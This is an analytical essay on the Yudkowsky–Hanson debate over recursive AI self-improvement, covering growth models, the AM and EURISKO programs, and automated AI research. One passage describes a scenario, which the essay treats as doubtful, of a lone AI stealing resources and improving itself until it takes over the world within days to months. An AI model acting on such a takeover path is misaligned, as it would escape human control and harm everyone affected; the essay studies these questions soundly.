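Yudkowsky made a better argument in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a blog post of 1 December 2008, which no longer required every reasonable function to be flat or sharp. He argued that a process applied to itself should either flatline or "FOOM", his word for extremely rapid self-improvement, because growth at a gentle, human-like pace would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate. If they diminished slightly faster, the process would fizzle, and if they diminished slightly more slowly, it would explode.

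Four days later, in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he gave a deliberately unrealistic example. Computer chips had been doubling in speed about every 18 months, with human researchers whose brains ran at a constant speed. If the researchers were themselves software running on those chips, they would work twice as fast after the first doubling, so the next would take 9 months and the one after that 4.5. Infinitely many doublings would fit into 36 months, turning steady exponential growth into a runaway.

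The argument is correct if steady growth means growth by a constant percentage. That requires p to be exactly 1, which economists call a knife-edge case. With p = 1.1 and c = 1, ability becomes infinite at time 10. With p = 0.9, ability is about 1,000 at that time, and its percentage growth rate is half what it was at the start.

But growth is far from fizzling out when its rate falls by half. Every value of p below 1 gives smooth growth without a runaway, so this outcome doesn't require fine tuning. Between 0 and 1, the AI gains more ability each month than the month before, though its percentage growth slows. Below 0, its gains shrink but never stop. With p = −1, for example, ability is only 4.6 at time 10 but still rising.

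Growth can become steady without fine tuning because k, the ratio of each gain to the one before, can change over time. A constant k would have to be exactly 1 for the gains to stay the same size. With p = 0.5, the gains in successive units of time are 1.25, 1.75, 2.25 and 2.75, so the ratio starts at 1.4 and falls towards 1. The process approaches steady growth from any starting level. Whether the real p is below 1 has to be measured.

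Another version of the argument concerns the timescale and applies even if growth is smooth. In 1998, Yudkowsky argued that an AI was unlikely to improve at exactly human speed, because computers and brains run at such different speeds, so people would see it as either stuck or explosive. But people would find a fairly wide range of speeds gradual. Suppose someone has no idea how long a tenfold improvement would take, and gives equal weight to every factor of ten between an hour and a thousand years. They would still put the chance that it takes between a month and 30 years at more than a third.

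The AI's starting speed isn't a matter of chance either, because progress goes at people's pace while they do most of the work. When the AI first contributes as much as they do, the project is only about twice as fast as before. It could speed up rapidly after that, but it would have to pass through roughly human speeds first.

In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky guessed that Intel's engineers would hardly slow down if they had to use ten-year-old computers, with chips perhaps doubling every 19 months instead of 18. A former Intel engineer replied in the comments that the time to design a chip depended closely on computing power, because the engineers relied on simulations. Yudkowsky said he had had no idea. If the engineer was right, better chips had been helping to produce better chips for years while the trend remained a steady exponential. The engineer's account is one person's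 rough estimate, and the industry was also hiring many more researchers, but it suggests that substantial feedback can coexist with steady growth.

### Thresholds and large ideas

Yudkowsky forecast in 1998 that an AI would stall and then jump. A smooth power law can't produce that pattern, because the AI accelerates throughout if p is above 1 and never surges if p is below 1. His forecast requires either a function f that is nearly flat at some levels of ability and steep at others, or improvements that come in large steps.

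*Sustained Strong Recursion* includes a flat stretch of this kind. Suppose the software researchers make no progress on chips for ten years of their own time, and then find a way forward. At 64 times human speed, that pause lasts only 57 days in the outside world. An AI could therefore hit a real obstacle and get past it before people had time to do much about it.

Thresholds can also come from the way an AI takes over its own development. *Modelling Continuous Progress*, a 2020 blog post, adapts a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In the adapted model, intelligence I grows at the rate I × (E + sI), where E is the constant effort of the outside world and s is the share of its own intelligence that the AI can apply to improving itself. If s switches from 0 to 1 at some level of intelligence, growth follows its old trend until that level and then abruptly accelerates. If s rises gradually,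 growth starts to accelerate earlier and more smoothly.

The post converts one pair of simulations into years by assuming that the economy now doubles about every 23 years, which its author calls irresponsible. With a gradual rise in s, the next three doublings take 9 years, 4 years and about 1 year. With a sudden switch, the next two take 23 years each and the third takes about 1 year. Both versions end in very fast growth, but only the gradual one gives people much warning. Whether progress jumps therefore depends on whether the AI takes over the work of improving itself all at once or piece by piece, as well as on how strong the feedback eventually becomes.

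Large ideas can also cause jumps. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky described an insight as a piece of knowledge that makes many problems easier to solve, as calculus did. An AI that found such an insight might improve a lot in one step.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, studied the power law with ideas that arrive one at a time, at random intervals. Their illustration uses a p of 1.39 and a starting growth rate equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months. If each idea improves the AI by 1 per cent, its ability takes about 4 months on average to double. If each idea makes it ten times better, its ability stays the same for about 15 months on average, then rises tenfold at once. The next three waits average about 6, 2.5 and 1 months.

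This second case looks much like the 1998 forecast, with a long stall followed by jumps that come closer and closer together. But feedback only makes the waits shorter, and whether the AI jumps at all depends largely on the size of its ideas. If p were exactly 1, the AI would still improve tenfold at every jump, but it would wait about 15 months each time. Li and colleagues also found that the randomness doesn't change the threshold for a runaway, which stays at p = 1.

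Yudkowsky never expected a real AI to follow his simple equation. On 10 September 1998, three weeks before he claimed that every such curve is flat or sharp, he used the equation to explain why self-improvement should differ from progress that evolution or technology drives from outside, but said he would bet all his worldly possessions that the AI would not follow it. He based his forecast instead on his design for a seed AI. If he was right that an AI would not follow the equation, its solutions are weak evidence for a sharp breakthrough, and the case for one depends on whether self-improving programs meet obstacles like the gaps in his ladder.

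## Where a self-improving program stalls and what restarts it

Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI to meet its largest gap just before it understood its own architecture. Until then it would improve in short bursts. Suppose a program can find slow loops in its own code and write faster ones. On its first pass it replaces 40 loops, on its second it replaces three that the earlier changes exposed, and on its third it finds none. It now runs faster, but it can make only one kind of improvement and has none of that kind left to make. If a programmer then enables it to detect when two routines do the same work, it can search all its code again for improvements.

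Better hardware can also end a stall, because the program can test changes that used to take too long to check. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky suggested that an AI with enough time might get past the obstacle without new hardware by searching ten times as widely at a tenth of the speed. He doubted that this would work if the obstacle lay deep in the architecture. The program in the example won't become able to detect duplicated routines by spending longer searching for slow loops.

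### Why architecture

Yudkowsky put the main bottleneck at architecture because a programmer has to know how the parts of a program work together before adding a new one. He wrote that an AI without this understanding "can only optimize optimizers", meaning it can only speed up the abilities it already has. An AI that has this understanding can write new abilities or design a better AI outright.

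He therefore thought that understanding architecture was probably the Transcend Point, past which self-improvement sustains itself. But he attached "no great force" to his claim that this was the last bottleneck, and called it just a guess.

In a message of 10 September 1998, Yudkowsky described the course he expected an AI to follow. He said the biggest gap in his own design was symbol formation, roughly the ability to form concepts. Once the AI had that ability, it would stall on its architecture, then break through and go on to human intelligence. He wrote that his guesses began only after this point, and then predicted a sudden jump to abilities far above human ones. In the message he therefore treated the first part of the breakthrough as a projection, although the essay calls the breakthrough's position a guess.

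The essay also gives reasons to doubt that understanding architecture would be enough. An AI that had optimised itself might still lack the raw computing power for human intelligence and, depending on how much power it had, could hit a bottleneck at almost any point. Yudkowsky asked whether he could improve himself without limit if he suddenly gained the ability to reprogram his own neurons. He didn't know, and thought he would accidentally cripple himself first. The comparison isn't exact because he would have lacked an AI's fast processors, but he would have started with human intelligence and full access to his own design.

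### AM and EURISKO

Yudkowsky cited one historical precedent for a bottleneck at this level, a program called EURISKO, which he said could not program new domains. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, had built it as the successor to AM, a 1976 program that looked for new mathematical concepts. Both programs relied on heuristics, rules of thumb about what is worth trying. Lenat described them in *The Nature of Heuristics* as "compiled hindsight".

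One of AM's heuristics was to define a new concept from the overlap when some but not all examples of one concept were also examples of another. *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) recounts that AM arrived at the prime numbers by applying this rule to factorisations that came in pairs. Another heuristic was to restrict an operation to an interesting special case. AM restricted addition to primes, found that the results were even numbers, and proposed a version of Goldbach's conjecture, an unsolved problem about writing even numbers as sums of primes.

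AM's progress then stalled. Lenat explained in *EURISKO* that AM had really been exploring short programs in the language Lisp. It stored each concept's definition as Lisp code and made new concepts by altering that code. For example, changing "set" to "list" in the definition of a set of sets produces another sensible concept. Lisp suits mathematics so well that small changes to a two-line definition often produced something useful. But AM built new definitions out of old ones, and once they were half a page long, the same kinds of change rarely did. AM also couldn't devise powerful new heuristics for the fields it had opened up. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown considered this its ultimate limitation.

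Lenat's remedy was to have the program explore heuristics too. In EURISKO, heuristics could examine and change other heuristics just as they changed mathematical concepts. For example, under one heuristic, any operation with a long record of success was worth generalising. EURISKO applied this to a heuristic labelled H12, replacing an "and" in its conditions with an "or". The new version's conditions were met much more often, but it was actually relevant no more often than before. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, including one that became permanent, against replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions.

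This was a small-scale version of the loop Yudkowsky had in mind, since the program had improved the part of itself that made improvements. It had taken Lenat years to get that far. His early heuristics each consisted of two large blocks of code, some more than a page long, and altering them almost always produced rubbish. Lenat restarted the process by changing how the program represented its own rules. He split the blocks into many small labelled pieces, reducing the average length from 60 lines to 3, and useful changes became common only after that. EURISKO later changed some of its representations itself. When its lists of the parts in a computer chip grew too long, for instance, it divided them into separate lists of gates, wires and so on.

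### What EURISKO achieved, and how its runs petered out

EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game with more than a hundred pages of rules, in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. Lenat entered 146 concepts from the game by hand and gave the program a conventional fleet of 20 large ships. The program then used 1,300 hours of computer time to simulate battles between altered fleets and draw design rules from the results. Its final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small missile weapons. The fleet won the national tournament in 1981, where most opponents had brought about 20 large ships each.

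Much of this success came from loopholes. A hit on a ship's crew cut the crew to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them crews of 101. The first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship.

As EURISKO used up its ideas for Traveller, its list of things to try shrank, and a few days later it folded what remained into its general list for games. The organisers then changed the rules, which made many of its best designs illegal or useless but created new loopholes, and EURISKO won again in 1982. In this case, a change from outside the program made new improvements possible. Some of what EURISKO had learned also carried over, including a rule that the best choice is usually nearly but not quite extreme.

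In mathematics, the program ran for 500 hours and produced about a thousand new concepts, of which 200 proved interesting. Eleven of those were valuable new heuristics, but none was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat thought that people might already have found nearly everything the program's methods could find, or that he had organised its mathematical knowledge too rigidly.

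EURISKO could also edit parts of its own code. Lisp has a slow test for whether two things have equal contents and a fast one for whether they are the same object. EURISKO found that the fast test could sometimes replace the slow one, and made that change in its own code. Most of these substitutions introduced bugs, though a few helped. Lenat had also written the program's control code, which selects what to work on next, in a form that EURISKO could modify. Every attempt to modify it had caused bugs, partly, he wrote, because EURISKO had "an inadequate mastery of programming".

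This fits Yudkowsky's diagnosis well. EURISKO could make local substitutions but couldn't redesign the part of itself that organised everything else. However, Haase's account suggests that a program can also stall for a narrower reason. After partly rebuilding AM and EURISKO, he concluded that discovery stops when a program can't use its new concepts to find more. AM's concept of number came from a heuristic that looked for a standard way to represent things that were alike in some respect. But the heuristic could recognise only a few simple kinds of likeness between lists, and the concept it produced had no structure for it to work on, so AM used the heuristic only once. A better design for that heuristic might have kept AM going, even if AM had no general understanding of its own architecture.

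### How much of the work was Lenat's

Lenat went through EURISKO's results about every 12 hours of machine time. He removed heuristics he judged invalid or undesirable and rewarded those he understood and liked. He credited about 60 per cent of the first Traveller win to himself and 40 per cent to the program, and said neither could have won alone. He wrote that EURISKO had come up with all the unusual designs, but that he had noticed errors that would have wasted enormous amounts of its time. Lenat told the journalist George Johnson that he had never played the game by hand, so he contributed by judging the program's work rather than by knowing how to win.

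Lenat's interpretation also made AM look more capable. Haase points out that the concept we would call "numbers" was represented in AM as a collection of lists whose elements were all the same symbol. Lenat connected these lists to counting by naming them "numbers".

Ritchie and Hanna (1984) argued that AI research often depended on impressive programs whose theoretical content was unclear, and used AM as an example. They found its techniques "somewhat obscure" despite its performance. Lenat conceded that parts of his write-up were sloppy and strongly agreed with their general point, though he wished they had chosen someone else's program. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a success but also a "methodological failure", because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to explain why it had worked or why it had stopped.

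For decades, almost nobody could check how EURISKO would do without a person pruning its results each morning. In late 2023, after Lenat's death, programmers found the source code of AM and EURISKO in an archive of old Stanford files, as White_Flame recounts in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*. EURISKO now runs again, according to the repository *EURISKO*, by seveno4, so someone could repeat its runs without the pruning.

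These doubts apply more to EURISKO's successes than to its stalls. If Lenat's pruning accounts for much of what the program achieved, it would probably have stalled sooner without him. EURISKO is still decent evidence that self-improving programs get stuck, but it's poor evidence of how far one can go by itself.

### Lenat's lesson

Lenat concluded that programs like EURISKO stalled because they had too little knowledge. He and Edward Feigenbaum, a colleague at Stanford, argued that a program with only general methods has too many possibilities to search. From 1984 Lenat led Cyc, a project to enter a vast amount of common-sense knowledge by hand so that later programs would have enough to learn from.

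Hanson cited this lesson against Yudkowsky in 1998, in their dispute over large and small insights. If Lenat, who built EURISKO, thought that most of the big wins had already been made and that progress now depended on collecting small pieces of knowledge, EURISKO was an odd precedent for a breakthrough. Yudkowsky answered, "Lenat's wrong." He said that Cyc had failed all its major goals, while EURISKO had achieved a lot with one big idea, that heuristics which work in any domain can also improve heuristics. He agreed that common-sense knowledge might be important but thought that a semantic net, a web of concepts joined by labelled links, could not hold it.

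EURISKO's record doesn't show whether Lenat or Yudkowsky was right. Lenat had to type in 146 concepts before the program could start on Traveller. Yudkowsky would say that a program able to write its own new domains wouldn't have needed this help, but a program that already knew about ships, weapons and budgets wouldn't have needed it either. Cyc's troubles don't settle the question, since Yudkowsky blamed the form in which it stored knowledge. Today's language models suggest that each was partly right. They draw on very broad knowledge, as Lenat thought a capable program must, but they acquired it by training on text rather than from people entering it as a web of concepts.

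### The stages in the 2002 paper

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky divided the single bottleneck of 1998 into several lists of stages. One list describes how well an AI understands code. At first, it can only rewrite code without changing its method, as a compiler does. At the next stage, it understands what the code is for. For example, it knows that a stack, which always returns the newest item first, does the same job whether its items are stored in one block of memory or in a chain. In 2002 he thought no AI could work this out on its own, but today's coding models handle it routinely.

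Later, the AI can connect simple measures of its own thinking, such as how quickly it recalls a concept, to the algorithms responsible, so it can invent and test new ones. At the highest level, it understands how all its processes combine to produce intelligence and can add a new process that contributes to the whole. Yudkowsky stressed that an AI able to invent algorithms won't necessarily invent good ones. It might understand its own architecture and still design worse parts than its programmers do, in which case passing the architecture bottleneck would not be enough for a breakthrough.

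Another list concerns how the AI finds improvements. The right-hand column of the table shows what people watching the project would expect to see.

| How the AI finds improvements | What observers would see |
|---|---|
| It applies a fixed set of routines until nothing is left to change | A burst of faster code, then nothing, even with more computing power |
| It searches, as a chess program searches through moves | More computing power brings more improvements of the same few kinds, at a steeply rising cost |
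| It understands programming well enough to see many possible changes, mostly minor | The AI rarely runs out of work, but new kinds of improvement appear only after programmers upgrade it |
| Some of its changes make it more intelligent or more creative | New kinds of improvement sometimes appear after the AI's own changes |

Better hardware helps least for its cost at the search stage. Suppose the first improvement takes an hour to find, and each one after that takes ten times as long as the one before. The program finds four in its first seven weeks, but the fifth takes more than a year. A computer ten times faster would find five in the same seven weeks. Better hardware can therefore restart a stalled search many times without leading to a breakthrough.

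The list leaves out open-ended self-improvement, the stage after its last row. An AI at that stage no longer needs programmers, because the improvements it can see at one level are enough to get it to the next, where it sees more. Observers could test for this by having the programmers stop work for a while. An AI in the third row would run out of minor changes to make and stall. One in the fourth might find some new improvements before stalling, and only an AI past the open-ended point would keep finding more.

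EURISKO doesn't fit neatly into one row. Its rule about nearly extreme designs helped it find later ones, which resembles the fourth row, but its changes to its own control code never worked. An AI may therefore be at different stages in different parts of its design, and people who watched only its successes would think it was further along than it was.

The paper's stages describe how the AI and its programmers divide the work. Observers could also tell these stages apart by asking what would happen if the AI stopped contributing. Early on, the schedule would hardly change. In the third stage, the project would slow badly but keep its supply of new ideas. In the fourth, it would also lose some of those ideas. If the AI then came to lead the work, progress would barely slow if the programmers left.

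### From past stalls to a future breakthrough

Many self-improving programs had stalled by the time Yudkowsky was writing. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) reports that many researchers had come to dismiss the idea of a machine that improves itself without limit as the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall agreed that they were right about many particular programs but questioned whether this was true of every possible one.

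Hall's best arguments concern processes that have not stalled. Evolution, like AM, searches for new structures and builds on what it finds, so if AM's stall were typical, evolution should have got stuck at single-celled life. Individual scientists have limited memories and lifespans, but science as a whole has shown no upper bound on what it can learn. Hall argued that if people can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can also build one that emulates the scientific community.

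These examples make it less likely that every self-improving program must stall for good. They support the idea of a sudden breakthrough much less strongly, because evolution took billions of years and Hall himself describes the growth of science as an exponential trend.

Yudkowsky's prediction also requires a point past which a program will improve itself much further. Past failures can't show that such a point exists, because programs that fall short of it will stall, as will every program if there is no such point.

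We could learn more from a trend across many programs. As k, the ratio of each gain to the one before, gets closer to 1, a program's total improvement grows by larger and larger steps. If the total improvement before stalling grew in this way as programs became more capable, that would suggest they were approaching a threshold, while totals that levelled off would be evidence against one. AM and EURISKO can't be used for this comparison because they worked on different tasks and Lenat intervened throughout.

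On 3 February 1999, Yudkowsky replied to a correspondent who had argued that improvement in any field eventually limits itself. He answered that this was known to be true only of a constant intelligence that keeps examining the same problem. In his experience, a very slight increase in intelligence was enough to get past most major bottlenecks, so he expected a self-improving program to get past its own. He admitted that he couldn't know whether the same would hold for an AI, and assumed it "for lack of a better-supported alternative".

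The assumption is partly reasonable, since a slightly better mathematician sometimes solves a problem that defeated everyone else. But that mathematician comes from outside the group that was stuck, just as Lenat's redesign of the heuristics and the new Traveller rules came from outside the program. A program that has used up every improvement it can find cannot make itself slightly more intelligent. To have a breakthrough on its own, it must become intelligent enough to find the next range of improvements before it runs out of the current one.

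## Many small improvements, with the easiest taken first

Hanson expected a self-improving AI to find its next improvements harder to reach than its last ones. Anyone with several ideas tries the most promising first, so the remaining ideas are less likely to work or take more effort. In the exchange of 8 September 1998, Hanson added that large, easy improvements are very rare, so growth comes mainly from many small ones. He also argued that growth is social, with a whole economy improving together rather than a single creature improving itself alone. He thought people had learned similar lessons from trying to write AI programs.

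Any of these claims could be true without the others. Small improvements might come very quickly, for example, or one company might make nearly all of them.

### Hanson's list

On 25 September Hanson turned the first claim into a simple model. In it, an AI has a list of ideas for improving itself and some indication of which are promising. Each idea either fails completely or makes the AI 10 per cent better. He based this on a message from earlier that day, in which Yudkowsky said that a big gain would probably lead the AI to redesign itself "from 1.1 to 2.0, or at least 1.0 to 1.1".

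The AI has to evaluate ideas until it finds one that works, and then implement it. A better AI does both faster. But it has already used the easy ideas, so it has to evaluate more ideas for each success. If half the ideas work at first, it evaluates two on average to find one that works. Once only one in 20 works, it evaluates 20 on average, so it must evaluate ideas ten times faster to keep finding good ones at the old rate.

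Hanson gave no figure for how quickly the work grows, but the outcome depends on it. Say the first success takes 100 days, and each success makes the AI 10 per cent faster. If the next success takes 5 per cent more work, it takes about 95.5 days, a fall of 4.5 per cent. If it takes 15 per cent more work, it takes about 104.5 days, a rise of 4.5 per cent. These small differences compound. After 50 successes the AI is about 117 times as fast as it was at the start, but the time it needs to get there varies a lot:

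| Extra work for each success | Time for 50 successes | Time for the next one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 5.4 years | 10 days |
| 10 per cent | 13.7 years | 100 days |
| 15 per cent | 50 years | 2.5 years |

The rows behave like the power law y' = c·y^p, where p is about 1.5 in the first row, exactly 1 in the second and about 0.5 in the third. Growth runs away only in the first row, after about six years, and doesn't stop in any of them. So harder problems alone don't produce the flat bottlenecks that Yudkowsky expected, and they prevent a runaway only if the work required grows at least as fast as the AI's ability to do it.

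Hanson asked why an AI's abilities should improve faster than its problems get harder, when this had not happened in areas such as computer hardware. His model doesn't show that an AI's abilities won't improve that fast.

### A smarter AI writes a new list

Yudkowsky welcomed this as "the kind of argument I wanted to hear". He agreed that an AI at one level of intelligence would find improvements easy at first and harder later. But he thought the succession of levels mattered more, and that the key steps from one level to the next would be changes to the AI's architecture.

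Hanson replied that the same rule applies to architecture. A programmer has a list of possible architectural changes, which differ in their chance of working, their benefit and the effort they require, and naturally tries the best ones first. A few days earlier, in *AI big wins*, Hanson (1998) had pointed out that people had long been redesigning AI architectures without any sharp departure from past trends.

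Yudkowsky said he meant the levels an AI pushes itself through, not the ones a programmer tries. He argued that the AI can write a new list of possible improvements whenever its intelligence jumps. If it can't, the jump was too small and the AI has hit a bottleneck. He conceded that each list by itself would probably behave as Hanson described.

The AI's later progress could depend greatly on how hard the new list is. Suppose every list contains ten successes, each of which takes 15 per cent more work than the one before. The AI finishes its first list in about 1,230 days and ends up 2.6 times as fast. If each new list is as easy as the first, the AI finishes the second in 475 days and the third in 183. Successes come more slowly towards the end of each list and then suddenly faster when the next one begins, which is a mild version of the 1998 forecast. But if the second list starts at the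 difficulty where the first one stopped, the AI takes about 1,920 days to finish it.

So Yudkowsky's reply shows how an AI could escape the slowdown, but not that it would. In this example, the AI speeds up only if each new list is less than 2.6 times as hard as the last. Hanson's question about single ideas also applies to whole lists.

On 28 September Hanson granted that an AI could add new ideas and re-rank the old ones. But he said that many familiar growth processes also do this, and that they had rarely produced superexponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate keeps rising. He asked for an argument for expecting AI to be different.

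Yudkowsky's best answer was to distinguish improvers that stay the same from improvers that change. This implies that the record of human engineers is weak evidence about the lists of improvements a more intelligent engineer would write. The distinction is a reason to distrust Hanson's comparison, but it doesn't estimate how much easier the improvements on the new lists would be. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) makes a similar complaint about later work, arguing that the leading philosophical defences of rapid self-improvement rest on growth assumptions with too little support.

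### Would the big ideas fit on one page?

Hanson argued that if most progress in AI came from half a dozen big insights, they would fit on one short page, and anyone who read and understood it would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. This was very far from true, so he concluded that AI needed lots of little insights, which take years of reading and experience to accumulate.

Yudkowsky had described the history of AI as a few big wins among a great many useless failures. On 10 September Yudkowsky responded to the test by stating five of those wins in a sentence each:

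- HEARSAY II, a program for recognising speech, used many small procedures that all read and changed a shared store of data.
- David Marr's theory of vision extracted simple features from an image and then built complex features out of the simple ones.
- Neural networks catch a pattern in many small trainable elements, so nobody has to program it explicitly.
- Copycat, a program for solving analogies, built each analogy from smaller links and groups.
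- EURISKO used heuristics to improve heuristics.

He argued that an insight can be short and still take years to understand. For example, general relativity says that gravity is a curvature of space-time and that an object in free fall follows a straight line through it. Yudkowsky called this a single big insight into science, a complicated structure that contains many small insights and a few large ones.

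This is a good answer to the test as Hanson worded it, because the word "understood" can cover years of study. But anyone who gives this answer also grants part of his point, because if people can use a big insight only after learning many small ones, an AI will need the small ones too.

Yudkowsky also cited the biologist H. Allen Orr, who had calculated that the sizes of the mutations behind an adaptation follow an exponential curve, with a few major ones and far more minor ones. On that curve, mutations more than twice the average size make up about 14 per cent of the total number and 41 per cent of the total effect. This gives some support to both men, since large mutations have a disproportionate effect but smaller ones still account for most of the total.

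Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, is a more relevant test. One commenter on *foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement*, a post sympathetic to the idea of sudden takeoff, observed that the main methods behind today's models would each fit in a paragraph or a page. These include attention, which lets a model weigh different parts of its input, and gradient descent, which adjusts its weights step by step to reduce its errors. A programmer could build a small language model from such a page. Building a competitive one also takes much practical knowledge about data, hardware and training runs that go wrong, so Hanson's test would still mostly support his view.

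Another commenter on *foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement* pointed out that newer architectures such as RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba match but do not substantially outperform the transformer, the standard design for language models. The commenter inferred that they share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scaling. The AI researcher Richard Sutton drew a similar conclusion, which he called the "bitter lesson", from decades of AI history. As *Learning the Bitter Lesson at EconLog* (2026) summarises it, researchers keep trying to build human expertise into their programs, and these programs keep being overtaken by methods that make better use of growing computing power. In chess, for instance, brute-force search on specialised hardware beat programs that relied on human knowledge of the game.

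This history partly supports each side. Yudkowsky was right that a few simple ideas could matter enormously, and neural networks were on his list. But the benefits of neural networks arrived over decades. Researchers knew how to train networks with several layers by the late 1980s, long before they had the hardware and data to get today's results. So even an idea that eventually changes the whole field need not cause a sudden jump.

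### If small insights come much faster

John Clark, another member of the Extropians list, asked what would happen if AI needed a billion small insights but the rate of finding them rose astronomically. On 11 September Hanson replied that he would first need a reason to expect such a rise. Clark also argued that an AI could pass on improvements directly, without waiting for biological evolution. Hanson agreed that this would speed up progress if all else were equal, but questioned by how much, and whether all else was equal.

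Clark had found a gap in the objection. An accumulation of small improvements makes jumps less likely, but it can still be extremely fast. The AI whose successes each need 15 per cent more work than the last takes 50 years to achieve its first 50. If a thousand times as much research effort made the work go a thousand times faster, the same 50 successes would take 18 days, although each would still take longer than the one before.

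In 1998 there was no obvious source for a thousandfold increase. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, suggests that automating AI research could be one. Only thousands of people work on frontier AI research, and because companies can copy AI systems and run them in parallel, automation could add the equivalent of millions more. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI systems were completing 26 per cent of its AI research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. GovAI thinks the feedback could outweigh diminishing returns, but describes the evidence as preliminary.

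Having a thousand times as many researchers won't necessarily make research a thousand times as fast, because some will duplicate each other's work or wait for the same experiments. They may also be slow to pick up the little insights that Hanson said come from experience. Even the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, has long argued that current models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities (Patel, 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*).

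### Sudden changes in evolution and in growth

Yudkowsky accepted that human evolution had produced no big wins in the past 50,000 years. But he argued that species stay much the same for long periods and then change suddenly, a pattern biologists call punctuated equilibrium, so people who look at too short a period will miss the changes. He said there had been no big social change since agriculture and cities, and no big win in computing since the transistor.

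Hall's main example was the rise of the Cro-Magnons. By his account, they appeared in Europe about 46,000 years ago, and the Neanderthals had disappeared within 6,000 years. The Neanderthals had brains about 10 per cent larger, but their technology had stayed essentially constant for 100,000 years. Hall thought a difference this large needed a qualitative explanation, such as a general ability to learn that the Neanderthals lacked.

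Hanson replied in 1998 that such breakthroughs were short only compared with a million years, and that they changed growth rates more than levels. He later gave a different explanation of human success, arguing in *The Age of Em* that humans beat other primates mainly by sharing culture (passage reproduced in Muehlhauser 2016, *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*). Culture plausibly has a threshold below which each generation loses most of what the last one learned, so a modest change in the brain could have been enough to start culture growing.

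If Hanson is right, the human case is a poor model for a single AI that becomes brilliant on its own, because human gains came from many people learning from each other. But his explanation also allows a small change in design to have an enormous effect once it crosses a threshold, which is close to what Yudkowsky was predicting.

Hanson expected economic growth to speed up. In *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts*, he summarises his June 1998 essay on two modes of growth. People's preference for spending now rather than later limits investment in the familiar slow mode, while only the world's wealth limits it in the fast mode. He thought historical trends suggested a switch to the fast mode in about 150 years. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later statement in which he predicted a transition within the next few centuries that would last about a decade, after which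 the economy might double every few months instead of every 15 years. He explained that doubling times had been fairly steady because a typical innovation is tiny compared with the world economy.

The distinction between rates and levels matters less when the new rate is this high. If the economy began to double every three months, it would be less than 1 per cent larger the next day, but 16 times larger after a year and about a thousand times larger after two and a half. Hanson's history is therefore evidence against an overnight leap, but not against change that people would struggle to keep up with. His ten-year transition would at least give them some warning.

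### Why one team should not outgrow the world

By 2008 Hanson was putting more weight on his claim that growth is social, as in the UberTool example from the posts he and Yudkowsky collected.

*The Age of Em* describes the scenario Hanson doubted in more detail. A small team with one AI and very few resources finds a big innovation in AI architecture, which helps the team and its AI find several related innovations. Eventually the AI is better than the rest of the world combined at some mixture of stealing resources and making itself smarter, and within days to months it takes over the world. Hanson said this looked suspiciously like the plot of a comic book about a super-villain. The scenario requires a very powerful set of architectural innovations that nobody has yet discovered, and a team that finds them first and keeps them secret for long enough.

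He gave 15 reasons for thinking this unlikely. He argued that in 60 years of AI research, architecture had mattered only modestly, new architectures had become rarer, and progress in algorithms had seemed to follow progress in hardware. He also compared brains to cities and economies, where having many capable parts matters more than the overall plan. Of research in general, he wrote that most progress doesn't come from a few geniuses and that intelligence isn't vastly more productive there than in other work.

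One of these claims has held up poorly. The transformer appeared in 2017, a year after the book, and researchers have since proposed many alternatives to it. Those alternatives perform about equally well, which fits Hanson's view that architecture matters only modestly, although an undiscovered design might do much better. One reader of Muehlhauser's post complained that the works Hanson cited supported his claims much less strongly than he suggested, and Muehlhauser agreed.

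Hall, in another comment on the post, thought Hanson was probably right that no single AI would run away by itself. He expected a different feedback loop, in which AI starts to work, people notice, and money and talent pour in. Hardly anyone invested in aviation before 1910, but investment boomed once people realised that aeroplanes worked, and by the end of the 1920s Pan American was flying scheduled international routes. Such a boom speeds up a whole industry, including the leader's rivals.

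### Hall's accountant

Hall had already worked out why a lone AI might do better to trade. In the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3* (2009), he estimated that about 30,000 people were working to improve AI. He assumed that together they improved it as fast as computer chips improved under Moore's law, which is about 59 per cent a year if chips double in power every 18 months. An AI with the ability of one researcher would contribute a thirty-thousandth of this, improving itself by about 0.002 per cent a year.

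Hall concluded that such an AI would be much better off hiring itself out as an accountant and spending its salary on new hardware. It would then benefit from everyone else's progress, which would be much faster than any it could make alone. It couldn't expect to catch up later either, because Intel would also be getting better at designing chips. Hall said the conclusion would hold even if the AI devoted all its resources to research and the field needed only 300 people to keep up its pace. In that case the AI would improve itself by about 0.2 per cent a year.

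This argument is strong against one human-level AI improving itself in isolation, but much weaker against a company that runs the equivalent of a million researchers, more than 30 times as many as Hall counted in the whole field. Trade also helps only with things that are for sale. An AI company can buy chips, but its leading rivals usually sell the use of their best models without sharing the weights or training methods.

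Hall also considered a larger case, in which all 30,000 researchers resign, 30,000 AI copies replace them, and the researchers' salaries go to renting computers for the copies. The hardware gets cheaper, and the copies improve their own software at about the same pace. After a decade they do the work of about 5 billion people, so their capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 each year. Hall called this an upper bound and expected real progress to be slower, because technologies mature and the slowest part of a system holds back the rest.

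But Hall's calculation assumes an answer to the question that Hanson and Yudkowsky were disputing. It keeps the percentage rate of software progress constant while the research force grows from 30,000 to 5 billion. This is the middle row of the table for Hanson's list, where problems get harder at exactly the rate that researchers get faster. If problems got harder more slowly, growth would exceed Hall's upper bound.

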